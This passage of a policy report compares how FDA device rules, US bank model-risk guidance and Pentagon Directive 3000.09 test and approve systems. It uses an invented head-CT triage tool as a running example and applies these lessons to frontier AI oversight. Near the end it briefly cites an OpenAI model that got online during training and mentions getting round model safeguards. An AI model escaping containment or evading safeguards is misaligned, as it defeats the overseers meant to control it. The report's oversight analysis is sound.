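American regulators of medical devices, banks and weapons have had much longer than New York's state agencies to work out how to turn policies into tests. Each has settled on different rules for who can refuse permission, what evidence counts and what happens when a system changes. Their rules also cover some AI systems directly, including the head-CT tool.

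### Medical devices need permission before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell the head-CT tool in the United States. For the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, a company must provide reasonable assurance, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. For a new type of moderate-risk device, the FDA can set requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Those later devices normally go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market.

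In 2018 the FDA created a category for software that prioritizes urgent scans, and the head-CT tool would belong to it. The company has to describe the algorithm and its limitations, and test the tool under a protocol written in advance. The test must include enough cases to estimate performance for each important patient group and scanner type. The tool may move scans up the worklist but not remove them, and a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way.

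The category's rules set no pass mark, but public summaries of several cleared tools give a goal of 80% for sensitivity, the share of bleeds that the tool flags. If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to exceed that goal, the result depends on the size of the test as well as the share of bleeds found. A tool that flags 36 of 40 bleeds (90%) would fail because its interval starts at about 77%, while one that flags 90 of 100 (also 90%) would pass because its interval starts at about 83%.

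### Approving model changes in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily count as such a change, so a company retraining every few months could spend much of the year waiting. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In its guidance, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

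An invented plan for version 4.2 of the head-CT tool might contain these terms:

- The company may retrain the model on new scans, including scans from two machines that the tool doesn't yet support.
- On 400 test scans that the developers have never seen, each new version must flag at least as many bleeds as version 4.2 without raising more false alarms.
- Sensitivity may not fall by more than three percentage points for any age group or scanner.
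- Hospitals receive the new performance figures before they install the update.

The company can release version 4.3 without another submission if it meets all these terms; otherwise, hospitals stay on version 4.2. A version that also detected skull fractures would need a new review however well it performed, because a plan can't add a new intended use.

The plan also has to prevent the company from passing by luck. Suppose an update that is really too weak has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the company tries 20 such updates, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

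1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test scans. It should also compare every update with version 4.2. If each version were allowed to be one point worse than the one before it, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule.

Evidence on how well the FDA's system works is mixed. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 FDA-authorised AI devices and found that 126 had gone through only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. In 2025, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall happens only when somebody finds a fault and acts on it, so a low number could mean either that the devices are safe or that people miss their faults.

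In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) route, because similarity to an older device doesn't establish that either device is safe. Change plans are still too new for anyone to know whether they let more bad updates through than separate reviews would.

### Banks and the "effective challenge"

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and look for money laundering. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it. They also withdrew three related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

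The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the old guidance's most useful idea, "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model throughout its life and get the bank to change it where necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their objections to have an effect. A validator who shows that a credit model underestimates defaults but can't get the lending department to stop using it has not provided an effective challenge.

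Validation has three parts. Experts examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it keeps working as customers and markets change. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do:

expected defaults: 10,000 × 2% = 200

standard deviation: √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

excess: (260 − 200) ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations

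Chance almost certainly wouldn't explain the difference if borrowers defaulted independently. But a recession hurts many of them at once, so the validator also has to check whether the economy changed or the model was wrong from the start.

A bank decides how thoroughly to check a model based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to consider their models together, since several may rely on the same flawed data. When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, but the bank still has to understand the model's design and compare its results with real outcomes. A hospital could make the same comparison for the head-CT tool by counting the bleeds it missed in scans from the hospital's own machines.

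The guidance does not require anyone outside a bank to approve a model before the bank uses it. The bank generally validates the model first, but in urgent cases it can start early if it limits or closely monitors the model's use. The 2011 letter called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance leaves the timing to the bank. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

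The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage these systems under their general risk rules, and the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. For now, a bank has detailed advice for checking a model that scores loan applications but not for an agent that negotiates repayments with borrowers.

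There is little public evidence on whether the guidance works, partly because supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential. One well-known failure came in January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, when JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that halved one trading unit's estimated risk from $132 million to $66 million. The unit later lost about $6.2 billion.

A spreadsheet used by a JPMorgan model divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, that gives 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or 4.8%, when the correct figure is 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or 9.5%. The bank's internal model-review team approved the model. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed because the trading unit wanted the model quickly. The case shows why reviewers need the standing to resist pressure, though a single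 failure can't show how often effective challenge succeeds.

### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the US military's rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is an under secretary responsible for research in the first decision and one responsible for acquisition in the second.

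For the first approval, the officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second, they need results from realistic tests that take account of what an enemy might do. They also need a full legal review, trained operators, a system for monitoring changes in use, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The weapon must keep its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. A tester can check the area limit by placing a dummy target just outside it.

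A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Smaller changes still go through tests to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Defense Department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent, and points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

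The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The person doesn't have to approve each attack. This requirement is much weaker than one for human control, although operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off.

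The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also be unclear. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they are, they count as semi-autonomous and don't need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the whole chain of software and equipment that finds, selects and attacks targets as a weapon system.

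Outsiders know very little about how well the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the Pentagon wouldn't discuss the reviews in detail. Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of these weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Without a public count of refusals and waivers, people outside government can't tell whether officials ever block a weapon.

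On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption with preventing enemies from manipulating the weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

A Senate committee wants to put the review process into law. Its draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would also require ways to intervene in or end an attack, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. These requirements are much easier to check than whether judgement was "appropriate". But the draft would assign much of the checking to the Pentagon's test office, whose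 budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Seven frameworks side by side

The table compares these regimes with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and three other frameworks. The column on the power to stop covers only what each framework itself requires.

| Framework | Trigger | Object | Checker | Evidence | Human power to stop | Publicity | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
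| US device rules | Sale for a medical use | One device and its intended use | FDA | Test results, software documents | Varies; for triage tools, normal reading continues | Summary of most authorisations | Refusal, recall, court action |
| US bank guidance | A model that matters to the bank | Each model, and all models together | Bank's own experts; supervisors | Validation, comparison with outcomes | Experts need standing to force changes | Very little | None for ignoring the guidance alone |
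| Directive 3000.09 | Development or use of a non-exempt autonomous weapon | The weapon, its missions and its operators | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests, training, legal review | Procedures to switch functions off | Rules public; reports go to Congress | No permission to develop or use it |
| EU AI Act | Sale or use of a high-risk system | One AI system | Provider or notified body | Technical documents, tests, logs | Override and stop | Public register for most Annex III uses | Ban on sale; fines |
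| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's choice or a customer's demand | Management system | Certification body | Policies, records, interviews | Left to the organisation | Certificate | Loss of certificate |
| Local Law 144 | Use of a covered hiring tool | Selection rates by group | Independent auditor | Impact ratios | None | Audit summary | Fines |
| White House accord | Signature | Company's safeguards | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Left to the company | Not specified | Safeguards roadmap | None |

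Only the device rules, the directive and part of the AI Act require permission from someone other than the developers before a system goes into use. But under the directive, the officials who review a weapon work for the department that wants it. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI, Local Law 144 requires a published ratio but sets no threshold for it, and the accord has no penalty.

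A framework can be strict in one column and lax in another. The directive requires some of the most demanding evidence but produces almost no public information, while Local Law 144 requires publication but very little evidence. A legislator could reasonably borrow the evidence requirements from one framework and the publicity rules from another.

### The head-CT tool in the United States and the EU

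A company selling the head-CT tool in both places could reuse much of its work. Both regimes require an outside decision before sale, a description of the software, test results, instructions for users and reports of serious incidents. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which the company probably already follows in Europe. The regimes differ most in what happens at the hospital.

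| Question | US device rules | EU device law and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale? | FDA | Notified body |
| What does the company have to show? | The tool is at least as safe and effective as a similar one on the market, and meets its category's requirements | The tool meets the requirements of both laws |
| Does it need results for separate patient groups? | Yes, for important groups | The AI Act requires them in the instructions only "when appropriate" |
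| Does the tool have to log its operation? | No general requirement | Yes, automatically |
| What does the hospital have to do? | Mainly report deaths and serious injuries | Assign competent staff with authority, monitor the tool, keep the logs it holds |
| How soon must the company report a death? | Normally within 30 days | Within 10 days |

The AI Act's duties for devices don't apply until August 2028, so for now the company has to meet only the older European device law.

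The American rules are more specific about testing than the AI Act. If patients over 80 are an important group for head bleeds, the company needs enough of their scans to estimate the tool's performance and has to give the results in its labelling. The AI Act may allow the company to leave them out.

The AI Act would do more than FDA review about the locum fault that the hospital's auditor found. The fault was in the hospital's own account settings, so the FDA could have reviewed the tool perfectly and still missed it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to give overseers the necessary authority and support. An inspector could therefore hold the hospital responsible, but only if someone tested a locum's account.

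Both regimes allow some planned updates. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment under that law. The company could use much the same plan for version 4.3 in both places. But EU device law has its own rules on significant changes, and the notified body may still have to review the update. A skull-fracture function would need a new review in both places.

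### Why matching clauses doesn't measure protection

The simplest way to compare frameworks is a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one document to those of another, like the one linking EN 18286 to ISO/IEC 42001. Crosswalks save companies work but are much less useful for measuring safety, because two clauses can cover the same subject and require very different things. Article 14 of the AI Act and Directive 3000.09 would both be marked as covering human oversight, but Article 14 requires that people can override a system's output, while the directive allows some weapons to choose and attack targets without further human decision.

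A count of clauses also omits whether anyone checks them. Suppose dangerous faults are spread evenly over ten subjects. Framework A covers nine of the subjects but relies on complaints, while Framework B covers only four but requires an outside test before sale. The percentages below are invented:

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a subject that the framework covers | 90% | 40% |
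| Of those, faults in systems that someone checks | 5% | 90% |
| Of those, faults that the checker finds | 20% | 60% |
| Of those, faults that the organisation has to fix | 50% | 90% |
| Fixed out of 1,000 faults | 4.5 | 194 |

The last row is the product of the four percentages multiplied by 1,000. Framework B leads to more than 40 times as many repairs as Framework A, even though Framework A matches more than twice as many clauses.

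*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) develops a more careful method for comparing AI policy, and applies it to China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, using information up to 15 August 2026. It scores each one's laws, standards and guidance together, because the best-known law may be only a small part of a government's approach. The criteria include whether these measures address serious risks, whether institutions can carry out the commitments and what protection the people affected receive.

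Each score corresponds to a described level and cites the provision that supports it, so a reader who disagrees can check the original text. The assessment also records what evidence was missing. It covers public benefit and innovation separately, so a generous research budget can't hide a lack of legal protection. A country gets no credit for having more computing power or a larger economy.

Prabhakar and colleagues state that they score what policies provide on paper, not enforcement or results. New York's hiring law, for example, looks fairly demanding on paper, but researchers found published audits from very few employers. A high score is therefore a reason to look for evidence of enforcement. Low scores are also useful because they can show that a policy contains nothing to enforce.

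Another way to compare frameworks is by how much harm they accept. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act to a safety engineering principle that some risks are intolerable, some are trivial, and those in between must be as low as reasonably practicable. On this reading, the Act bans the intolerable uses and requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. But Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

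In its directive, the Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting military objectives, and explicitly not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The FDA similarly accepts that a device will miss some bleeds if its benefits outweigh those misses. Comparing these judgements is more revealing than counting the clauses in each set of rules, although regulators may mean very different things by "acceptable".

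A buyer or legislator can learn more by tracing one realistic fault through each framework and recording who would find it, how soon, and who could order a repair. The FDA would probably miss the locum fault, for example, and Local Law 144 and the accord don't cover it. Bank-style monitoring might find it, because users' complaints would reach experts with the standing to demand a repair. A fair comparison would need many faults of different kinds, because someone choosing only a few could pick ones that favour their preferred framework.

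### Models without a single intended use

The FDA can test the head-CT tool because the company has to state what it is for. A general-purpose model might both summarise scan reports and write software. If an operator can connect it to any combination of 20 tools, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, which is more than any reviewer could test, even without considering who is using the model or why.

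Part of the solution is to test each use separately. A hospital that adopts a general-purpose model to summarise scan reports has given it an intended use, and can measure how often the summaries omit a bleed by comparing them with the original reports. Like a bank testing a purchased model, the hospital can do this without the provider's code. It should also keep an inventory of the model's uses, because staff may start drafting discharge letters with it without anyone testing that use.

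Banks' practice of considering models together may be even more valuable for AI systems. Suppose ten hospitals each use a system with a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten systems depend on the same general-purpose model, and that model causes the failures, the chance is 1%. An assessor who visited one hospital at a time would miss this danger, so a regulator needs to know which systems share a model.

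Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid the loan, but much of what a general-purpose model produces, such as advice or a plan, can't be checked against a single later event. The bank regulators avoided this problem by leaving generative AI out of their guidance.

FDA-style change plans could work for frontier AI if they set limits on what a model can do instead of defining an intended use. A provider might be allowed to release updates as long as the model stayed below set scores on tests of dangerous abilities, gained no new tools and passed the same refusal tests as before. An update that went beyond those limits would need an outside review. Frontier AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they usually decide for themselves whether a new model has crossed one. Under an FDA-style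 plan, the regulator would approve the limits and the tests in advance.

Directive 3000.09's list of changes that require a new review fits general-purpose models surprisingly well:

| Change to a weapon | Equivalent for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | New weights or standing instructions |
| Missions | New kinds of task, such as making payments |
| Surroundings | Move from internal research to public use |
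| Targets | New accounts or computers that an agent can act on |
| Enemy countermeasures | New ways to get round the model's safeguards |

The list would help an auditor decide when an old finding might no longer apply. It doesn't specify how large a change must be, because the directive requires a new review only when a weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one.

The most important lesson may be that review should start before a system is built. The FDA's review and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system being sold or used, so similar rules would have come too late for the OpenAI model that got online during training. The weapons directive requires permission before formal development, when officials can still refuse without wasting years of work. A similar rule for frontier models would require approval before a very large training run. Reviewers would have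 to judge a model that didn't exist yet, mainly from its developer's plans for testing and containing it, so they would need to review it again once they could test it.
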